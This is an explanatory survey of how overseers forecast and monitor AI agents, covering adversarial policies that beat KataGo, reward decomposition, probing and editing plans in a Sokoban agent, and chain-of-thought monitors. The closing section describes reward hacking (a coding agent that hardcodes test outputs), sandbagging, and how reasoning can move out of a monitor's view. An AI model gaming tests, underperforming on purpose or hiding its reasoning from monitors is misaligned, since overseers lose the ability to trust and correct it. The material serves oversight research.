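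### KataGo was almost certain of winning games it was about to lose

A value estimate can also be badly wrong, even in a superhuman agent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, an open-source Go program that works much like AlphaZero. The opponent steers the game towards an unusual arrangement of stones, in which KataGo leaves a large group open to capture. Although this opponent loses to amateurs, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players.

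In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In two samples of 25 lost games, the team found that KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the capture when it searched less, and 8.4 moves before when it searched more. An overseer who waited for the estimate to fall would therefore often have been alerted too late to save the game.

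In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and its position was good. From move 74 on, the opponent slowly surrounded a group of KataGo's stones. KataGo could have saved the group until move 189, and the team's Go expert thinks someone who had played for a few months might find the saving reply. KataGo played elsewhere, and the game went on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovery. In another game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss, while the opponent's estimate changed much more gradually.

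An earlier opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon under the scoring rules for computer Go. Playing without search, KataGo won 1.2% of 250 games, yet after its last move its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when it was one move from losing by 86.3. The opponent's value head put the opponent's chances at 98.6%, close to the true 98.8%, so a neural network can evaluate these positions correctly if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because it had learned from games against itself, which rarely reached such positions.

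More search helped only partly. The team tested ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion. Search could correct Leela's policy because Leela's value head was usually right, but KataGo's value head was wrong in these positions.

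The team also found that breaking up the dangerous arrangement by altering one stone sharply changed the activations of two or three channels in the 26th layer. An overseer might build a warning from those channels, but the team knew where to look only because it already had the losing games.

### Whether later versions improved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions of this kind as starting points for about 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 with search. But after more training, the opponent won 47% of its games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

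Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the exercise on newer networks. These are the best results of opponents trained to beat them:

| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The first of these opponents used a new trick, and the other two used variants of the old one. Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an opponent against each other for nine rounds, and separately built a Go program that used a different kind of network, a vision transformer. New opponents beat both programs, though the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched more.

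These win rates show that KataGo learned to handle the attacks it had trained on without learning to judge such positions in general. An overseer who tested KataGo's value estimate only on known attacks would have thought it more reliable than it was. The win rates don't show how confident the newer networks were while losing.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

A belief map supplements the value estimate with the places the agent expects to visit. Other methods split the estimate into parts that show what the agent expects to gain or lose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 16 works that explain an agent's actions by the states it expects and 10 that explain them by the rewards it expects.

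Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give each type of reward $c$ its own Q-value, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Training moves each part towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a')$$

The agent has to estimate all the parts using the same next action, $a^+$, which is the best one overall. An older method estimated each part using whichever next action was best for that part. In a small grid game, an agent trained that way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its "gold" estimate was based on collecting gold later, and its "treasure" estimate was based on taking the treasure, but it could not do both because taking the treasure ends the game. With the shared action, the team proves that the parts converge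 to their correct values when the agent stores them in a table. In the grid game, where the team could calculate the correct values, neural networks came very close to them.

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$, the method subtracts the Q-values type by type, giving $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$. When there are many types, it looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Take these invented differences for a spacecraft that fires its main engine instead of doing nothing:

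| Type of reward | Difference in favour of firing |
|---|---|
| Lower speed | +5 |
| Closer to the landing pad | +3 |
| Avoiding a crash | +1 |
| Fuel | −4 |
| Angle | −3 |

The disadvantages add up to 7. Speed alone does not outweigh them, but speed and distance together come to 8, so the explanation includes those two and leaves out avoiding a crash.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found much the same in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their agents landed safely and consistently, but the penalty for crashing hardly affected their choices, even near the ground. Their choices depended instead on *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards the game's designers had added to speed up learning, such as those for low speed and being near the pad. A developer who watched only the landings would have had no reason to suspect this. Such an agent might behave badly in a situation where going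 slowly towards the pad would not prevent a crash, although the team did not test this.

The split also exposed a fault in training that a single total would have hidden. The agent trained by the older method had large positive estimates for types of reward that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. The team traced this to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It made small errors, which later updates amplified.

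These are case studies by the people who built the method, but user tests give it some independent support. Beginners who saw reward bars described a game agent better, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* found the bars more useful than video summaries for identifying an agent's priorities.

The value estimate can only be split by the types of reward the agent receives. CoinRun gives a reward only for the coin, so an agent that runs to the wall would still have its whole value under "coin". Developers also need to record each type separately from the start of training, because they can't recover the parts from the total later.

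### Splitting the value by time

The other way to split the estimate is by when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace the single Q-value with a list:

$$\mathbf{q}(s,a) = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \text{everything later}\Bigr)$$

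The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, but different lists can have the same total. In their example, a drone can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. The lists are clearly different, with (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for the chest and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for the coins. For the grid robot on D, going left gives (0, 0, 0, 7.29) and going up gives (−2, 7.2). The −2 reflects the risk of sliding into the hazard on the next move, which the total of 5.2 does not show.

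To learn the list, the network predicts the next reward directly, then matches each later entry to the discounted entry one place earlier in the next state's list. Training on the total alone did not produce the right entries. The team did not have to start from nothing, though. They took Atari agents that other people had trained and used them as teachers for new agents with the longer output. In one reported run per game, the new agents scored slightly higher than their teachers:

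| Game | Teacher | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Training ran only about 10% slower, but the lists come from the new agent. An auditor who wants to know what the original agent expects would have to assume that its copy expects the same.

In Space Invaders, the list showed a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two were sharp peaks, 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40, so its timing was less certain. Every reward in these games counts as one point, so each entry is also the probability of scoring at that step. In Seaquest, the list for firing now showed a reward slightly sooner than the list for waiting, and after that the two were the same. The choice hardly mattered, so an overseer would have little reason to stop the agent over it.

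The lists show when points will come but not what the agent will do to get them. In the same team's later user study on Ms. Pac-Man, most people who saw a summary of the expected rewards still got the agent's goal wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead explains each action by the outcomes expected at each future step.

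### When a fall in the estimate is a usable alarm

How much a fall in the value estimate tells an overseer about the agent's next action depends on how the agent uses the estimate. If the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, the overseer is reading the same numbers that determine the action. In CoinRun, the value function was used only to guide training, and it had learned a different goal from the policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the split by reward type to agents that use value estimates only in training. For these agents, the parts can help a developer find faults in training but do not necessarily explain a particular move.

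The estimate also has to be accurate in the current situation. KataGo's was least reliable in the games where a warning would have been useful. A second value network, trained on different games, might have given a different estimate in time, as the opponents' networks did. But training Wang and colleagues' main opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the opponent learned only the weaknesses it happened to find.

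Even an accurate estimate measures expected reward, so it reflects danger to people only if the reward does. Suppose the courier robot finds a shortcut to the warehouse through a crowded corridor, which takes two moves instead of three. If its reward ignores people, the estimate rises from 8.1 to 9 as the robot turns towards the crowd. If someone then steps in front of the robot and forces it to stop, the estimate falls because the delivery will be late, and the fall triggers the overseer's alarm.

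Suppose the designers add a penalty of 20 points for hitting someone, and the first move into the corridor carries a 3% risk of that. The shortcut is then worth about 9 − 0.6 = 8.4, so the total still rises and the robot still takes the shortcut. But if the designers have split the value by type of reward, the collision part drops from 0 to −0.6, and an overseer can set an alarm on that part alone to go off before the robot enters the corridor. This works only if the designers thought of collisions before training and the robot met enough crowded corridors, at least in simulation, to estimate the 3% risk roughly correctly.

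## Sokoban: forecasting agents from their internal plans

An overseer who can read an agent's plan can act before the agent's value estimate falls. Researchers have tested plan-reading on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They decoded plans from an agent that has no world model, edited those plans to change what it did, and measured how well the internals of four agents predict each agent's next moves.

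### A puzzle with moves that cannot be undone

The player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved out. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved.

Other mistakes are harder to predict. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and the only other box and target left are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The player should instead push that box out of the way, put the far box on its target, and then return to the first. An overseer who wants to prevent this mistake needs a forecast before the first push.

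The reward encourages the mistake. An agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gains 10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount for every step.

### An agent that does better when it has to wait

DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a *tick*. The memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations per layer for every square. Each layer updates a square mainly from the squares next to it, but also from a pooled summary of the whole board.

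The agent that Bush and colleagues trained solved 97.3% of new levels like those it had trained on. On harder levels, it did better when they made it stand still for the first few moves while the network kept running. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that six of these *thinking steps* raised their own DRC agent's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with the extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

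Bush and colleagues also built corridor puzzles like the one above, with corridors of different lengths. To solve at least half of the puzzles, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of length 2, two steps for length 10 and three for length 14. This pattern would be expected if the agent worked backwards from the far end of the corridor. But the network could also have learned rules of thumb that take longer to apply on some boards, so the team examined the network's internals.

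### An arrow on every square

The team guessed that the agent plans using two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The team trained linear probes, like those used on AlphaZero, to predict these values from the agent's activations.

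The simplest probe reads only the 32 activations for one square in one layer and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself. For comparison, the team trained probes on the same square of the raw input, and also tried probes that read a 3×3 patch.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the agent never pushes a box off more than nine squares in ten. The team used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted arrows that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of real arrows that the probe finds):

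$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A probe with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. Averaging the score over the five values stops "never" from dominating. These averages, for the best layer, are calculated from the published scores for each value:

| What the probe reads | Where the agent will enter from | Where it will push a box |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the input | 0.23 | 0.25 |
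| 3×3 patch of the input | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations for one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations for a 3×3 patch | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The network has therefore computed something that the nearby input does not show. Also reading neighbouring squares adds little, so most of the information about a square is stored at that square. The predicted arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, although an arrow is sometimes missing or wrong.

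The arrows also change while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues gave it five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 episodes and decoded the arrows after each tick. On average, the arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. In hand-built levels, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one level, the first path ran down a corridor that the agent could not have used without cutting itself off, and a longer path replaced it within a few ticks. In others, the paths from two boxes led to the same target until one switched to another target.

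When the researchers added a wall across a planned path mid-episode, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in some levels but not in others. These are chosen examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

### A map rather than a list of moves

The agent could also store its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe received a layer's activations for the entire board, 64 times as many as a single-square probe received, yet these probes predicted actions only somewhat better than probes on the raw input. The team rejected the hypothesis that the agent stores its plan as a list of timed actions, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

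An overseer can therefore tell from the map that the agent will push one box right along the top wall and another down the left side, but not which it will push first. In Sokoban, pushing boxes in the wrong order can make a level unsolvable. To predict the next five moves, the overseer would have to work them out from the map, which often leaves several paths open.

### Making the agent take the long way round

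To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, the researchers edited them. A probe has a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each value $k$, and adding this list to the activations $\mathbf{g}$ at square $(x,y)$ pushes them towards that value:

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k$$

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting the levels expanded each set to 200. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route at every step, and added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of a similar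 size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random controls on the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of weights. Some random edits must have diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can do so. The trained probes diverted the agent far more reliably, and their effect was specific enough that it could still finish the level afterwards.

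Edits to the plan could also prevent mistakes. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without thinking time. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that sent the first box out of the way, let it solve such levels. An overseer could in principle correct a bad plan this way instead of stopping the agent, but would first need to know what a good plan looked like.

### Weaker control on difficult levels

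In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels. They object that the earlier interventions used simple hand-built levels, most of which need little long-term planning. This objection does not apply to the earlier probe scores, which came from 1,000 episodes on ordinary levels.

The forecasts were largely accurate. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4%, excluding the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. It correctly predicted at least 90% of the pushes that happened 50 steps later. The 90% figure counts only pushes that took place, so it doesn't measure how many predicted pushes never happened.

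For their interventions, the team changed the activations $\mathbf{h}$ only as much as they needed to raise the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{p})$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ holds the probe's weights. With $\mathbf{h} = (1, 3)$, $\mathbf{p} = (2, 0)$ and $\alpha = 10$, the score starts at 2, and the edit changes $\mathbf{h}$ to (5, 3), which scores 10.

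Across 24,000 test cases, edits to the box arrows changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The agent often ignored edits that would have pushed a box where it could not be retrieved. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, the success rate rose to 82.5%. For the arrows showing the agent's own path, the corresponding success rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

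The low figures for the agent's path are compatible with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reported, because the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues gave the agent two open routes and edited the activations along the whole short route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square in whatever game position came up, while the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. When they stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that. A single correction by an overseer may therefore not last, and a plan can drive behaviour even if an overseer can't use every part of it to change that behaviour.

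### Why the agent sometimes walks in circles

The same study used the decoded plan to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps.

The researchers suspected that the loops gave the agent more time to plan. At the start of a loop, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%. It then improved about 60% faster per step during the loop. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced individual loops with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more.

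In a final test, they trained new agents that could choose to wait, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited, while the total number of steps spent in loops or waiting stayed about the same. A few loops may still be accidents, but the evidence that most serve a purpose is strong, because it combines a readout with several changes to the agent's situation. It also gives an overseer a reason not to trust a plan decoded in the opening steps, when the agent is likely to revise it.

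### How the network draws its map

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the arrows arise and shows that an overseer can read many of them without a probe. Each of the three layers outputs 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that matches the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty mark where boxes will move, each for one direction, ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, 16 mark objects or the next action, and 21 had no pattern the researchers could identify.

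To check the labels, the researchers erased the values that chosen channels carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

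Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the earlier probe. For the agent's movement channels, the rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. The team thinks the probes were less effective because they also put weight on channels that merely vary with the plan. The rate is still lower for the movement channels because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

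The network builds a path in stages:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent switch on a few arrows next to them.
2. Other filters extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Those that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it cannot go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same filters carry these back along a path that has hit an obstacle and erase it.
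4. Where paths in different directions cross the same square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.

The team tested the last stage on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both paths appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one removed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths remained. A separate set of long-term channels avoids this competition, so the network can store a different direction for a second box that will cross the same square later.

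This account is much more complete than the one for Leela's look-ahead, but it is still partial. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, though the team found the main parts of the mechanism in four others.

### Whether the agent searches, and what for

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on how much the agent deliberates. The 2024 study defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. The team could not find a value for each plan in the agent's activations, so they reported, with low confidence, no sign of search. The 2025 study describes competing paths and a rule for choosing between them, and treats the strength of a path's activations as a rough internal value.

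On that basis, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Someone who thinks a mesa-optimizer must explicitly compare predicted rewards could reject that label, because the strength of a path's activations does not measure the reward the path would earn. For example, training penalizes every step, but the activations do not get weaker as a path gets longer. The agent usually prefers short paths because they take fewer ticks to extend from target to box and so form first.

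The team used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The mismatch between the internal value and the reward is harmless in Sokoban, but an overseer would want to find such differences, and watching the agent take short routes in ordinary levels would not have revealed this one.

### Predicting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues measured how much an agent's plan improves a forecast over guessing from the board alone, which none of the experiments above did. They tested four agents: MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA. For each one, they trained a separate network, the *predictor*, on up to 50,000 moves from the agent's games and tested it on another 10,000.

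The predictor had two tasks. The first was to predict the agent's next five actions, with no credit if any was wrong. The second was to predict whether the agent would stand on a particular square within five steps. The researchers painted this square blue, but it was otherwise an ordinary empty square and did not affect the reward. It could represent a place the overseer wants the agent to avoid.

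In every case, the predictor saw the current board and action. The team then added something from inside the agent:

- For MuZero, which plans with a learned model, they added the line of play that its search had visited most.
- For Thinker, they added every rollout it had made and a summary of the search.
- For DRC, they added its activations after each tick.
- For IMPALA, the non-planning agent, they added the activations of its last convolutional layer.

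With 50,000 training examples, using MuZero's plan raised accuracy in predicting the five actions from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans improved accuracy by a similar amount. Some errors are expected, because MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan.

The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately. Since IMPALA's activations helped too, the gain for DRC is not good evidence that the predictor had found a plan. Both sets of activations may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

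DRC's result looks modest compared with the detailed maps other researchers decoded. One reason may be that a map does not give the order of moves. Another is that Chung and colleagues trained their agents on 25 million moves, while Bush and colleagues used 250 million. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from thinking time emerged over the first 70 million moves of training. The predictor also had to find the useful patterns without labelled arrows. So the experiment compares readouts that need little interpretation, and it may understate what an overseer could learn from DRC with the right probes.

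### The square that did not matter to the agent

Plans helped predict visits to the blue square for MuZero and Thinker, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help at all. Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignore the blue square because it has no effect on their reward. This would be a serious limitation, since overseers will often care about things the reward leaves out.

The explanation is probably incomplete. The predictor could see the blue square on the board, and Bush and colleagues' probes can read from DRC's activations which squares the agent will enter. Together, these should help predict whether the agent will reach the blue square, though not whether it will do so within five steps. The failure may therefore be partly due to the predictor or the agent's shorter training.

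The success with MuZero also depended on the choice of world model. The original MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble the board, but Chung and colleagues gave their version a different world model and trained it to reproduce the whole board, so its plans could include the blue square. Developers who want readable plans could use this kind of world model too, and in Sokoban it did not harm the agent's play.

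### Reading the agent compared with simulating it

An overseer can also forecast an agent's behavior by running a copy of the agent in a simulator. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, though neither agent used it. They ran each agent's policy in this model for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. The resulting forecasts of both the actions and the blue square were better than those made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker.

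It worked so well because the world model was almost perfect. The agents always chose their top-ranked action, so a copy in an exact simulator would behave exactly like the original. Sokoban's rules provide such a simulator, so nobody would need to read a plan to predict the moves. The comparison matters in settings where no exact simulator exists.

The researchers therefore made the world model worse by shrinking it, by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, or by displaying the agent's character up to one step from its true position. In one example, the smaller model predicted that a box would pass through a wall. With random cancellations, the character gradually faded from the predicted pictures, and with false positions it vanished.

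Accuracy on the five actions generally fell less for plan reading than for simulation. An agent can still follow a plan it made with a faulty model, but a simulated agent has to react to pictures unlike any it saw in training and may do things it would never do in the real game. Neither method was consistently better for the blue square, because a plan based on a faulty model can also be wrong about where the agent will end up.

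The team read plans only from MuZero and Thinker and simulated only DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference in results between the two methods could come from the agents. They also trained only one agent of each type for each faulty setting, and all four played badly when the character's position was uncertain.

Simulation requires a copy of the agent that the overseer can run and a model that produces the same kind of input the agent receives. Such a model could be very difficult to build for a car that drives by camera. Reading a plan doesn't require a separate simulator, but the overseer needs access to the agent's internal computation while the agent is in use, and the agent must form a plan that the overseer can read.

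### From five steps to fifty

An accuracy of 87% over five steps may not be enough for a longer task. Suppose an overseer makes a new forecast every five steps, each has an 87% chance of being entirely right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten forecasts over 50 steps are right is

$$0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$$

At the 40% accuracy of the forecast without the plan, the same calculation gives about one in 10,000.

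The 25% figure relies on the strong assumption that errors are independent. Errors probably cluster in confusing levels, which would make a perfect run of forecasts more common. In the extreme case where every forecast was wrong in 13% of levels and right in the rest, 87% of runs would be perfect. The calculation also assumes that the overseer can look at the agent's new plan every five steps. Forecasting all 50 moves from the first position would be harder, since the plan may not reach that far and the agent may revise it.

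The figure is consistent with the finding that probes predict over 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. Those probes predict each push separately and do not have to give its timing, while this calculation requires every move to be right and in order. An overseer rarely needs that much accuracy. In Sokoban, knowing that the agent is about to push a box into a corner would often be enough, and a forecast that gets the walk there slightly wrong could still predict that push. Chung and colleagues did not measure accuracy for irreversible moves alone, which would be a more useful number.

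### Beyond a small grid

Some of the findings carry over to other networks. Bush and colleagues also examined an agent with 24 blocks and no memory, a common design for image processing. Probes for its box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for its own path improved up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned the boxes first. Edits to the early blocks also steered the agent. The team describes these results as preliminary.

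The method was harder to apply to a different game. The researchers trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which it eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. They could decode little about the agent's path through the rest of the episode, although the same probe had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They suspect that the agent actually plans towards a nearby object, such as a power pill, and that the 16-step concept only roughly matches this. They report no interventions for this game.

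If the researchers had stopped after the first probe, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. They could guess fairly easily what a plan in Sokoban would consist of, because the game is about moving boxes between squares. DRC also stores information about each square in a matching place, so they knew where to look. Bush and colleagues do not expect this to hold for agents without a spatial layout, such as networks that control simulated robot joints. Probes for those agents would have to read a whole layer at once, and researchers would still have to guess which concepts to look for.

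A decoded route also does not explain why the agent takes it. If the CoinRun agent had contained such a map, its arrows would have led to the end of the level, where the coin also was. Only a level with the coin elsewhere would have shown that the route did not depend on the coin. On that level, however, the map might have revealed the wrong destination before the agent set off, which neither the agent's value estimate nor its saliency maps did.

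## Language models: what reading the reasoning gives an overseer

The Sokoban researchers had to guess what a plan might consist of before they could decode one, whereas an agent built on a language model writes out some of its reasoning in words, as a chain of thought. OpenAI and other companies use RL to train such models to reason at length before they answer or act, and the agents run code, search files and send messages. An overseer can read the chain of thought without training a probe, but still has to find out whether it reflects what drives the agent's actions.

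### How a monitor reads a chain of thought

Agents write far more than people can read, so a second language model, called a *monitor*, usually reads it instead. The monitor receives the agent's instructions, a record of what the agent wrote or did, and a question such as "did the agent cheat on the tests?" People then look at the cases it flags.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of a model released that September, compares three versions of a monitor. The chain-of-thought-only monitor receives the inputs and the reasoning. The action-only monitor receives the inputs, the agent's actions and their results, and its final output. The full-context monitor receives the reasoning and the actions. The action-only monitor is the baseline, much as a forecast from the board alone was for Chung and colleagues.

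Suppose a coding agent has to pass a set of tests that no genuine solution can pass. It writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions might catch it, but in a long program the shortcut could look like an ordinary special case. If the agent first wrote in its reasoning that it could not solve the problem and would target the tests instead, a monitor that also reads the reasoning would have to infer much less.

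Reading a model's reasoning is most useful when innocent and harmful behaviour look the same from outside. OpenAI's tests suggest that an overseer can often recognise highly destructive behaviour from the actions alone. *Sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not find the right one or chose not to give it.

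### Why difficult tasks bring reasoning into the text

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and normally runs through its layers once for each token. If a problem needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to store intermediate results in the text it writes and build on them later. DRC, the Sokoban agent, also works in stages, but its intermediate results stay in its activations.

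Suppose a model cannot multiply 47 by 86 in one pass. It can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. Without those lines it would probably get the answer wrong, so anyone who reads them sees part of the real calculation. A model that can do the multiplication in one pass could leave the lines out, or write something unrelated, and still answer correctly.

How much of a model's reasoning an overseer can expect to read therefore depends on what the model can do without writing it down. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra could not have moved its reasoning into another part of the output. OpenAI also mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage without a chain of thought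 may have grown about tenfold.

A change in network design could move more of a model's reasoning out of the text an overseer can read. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token, as DRC does before each move. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

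### Measuring what a monitor can tell

Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can infer a given property of its behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI measures this with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of them to 12 models. They are of three kinds:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
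- *Process tests* use problems with few valid solutions, such as physics questions that require particular theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property tests* ask the monitor to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats.

OpenAI scores monitors by g-mean², the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears no honest runs.

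Monitors that saw the model's reasoning did substantially better on these tests than monitors that saw only its actions. They also generally did better when the model wrote more.

Intervention tests are harder to score than they look, because a model given a hint might have reached the same answer without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this with a score from MonitorBench, a set of tests by Wang and colleagues:

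$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint, target answer})}{R},\ 1\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances of the target answer with and without the hint, and $R$ is the smallest share of the target answers given with the hint that the hint can have caused. Suppose a model gives the target answer in 30 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. Then $R$ is 0.5. If the monitor flags 24 of those 60 answers, or 40%, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

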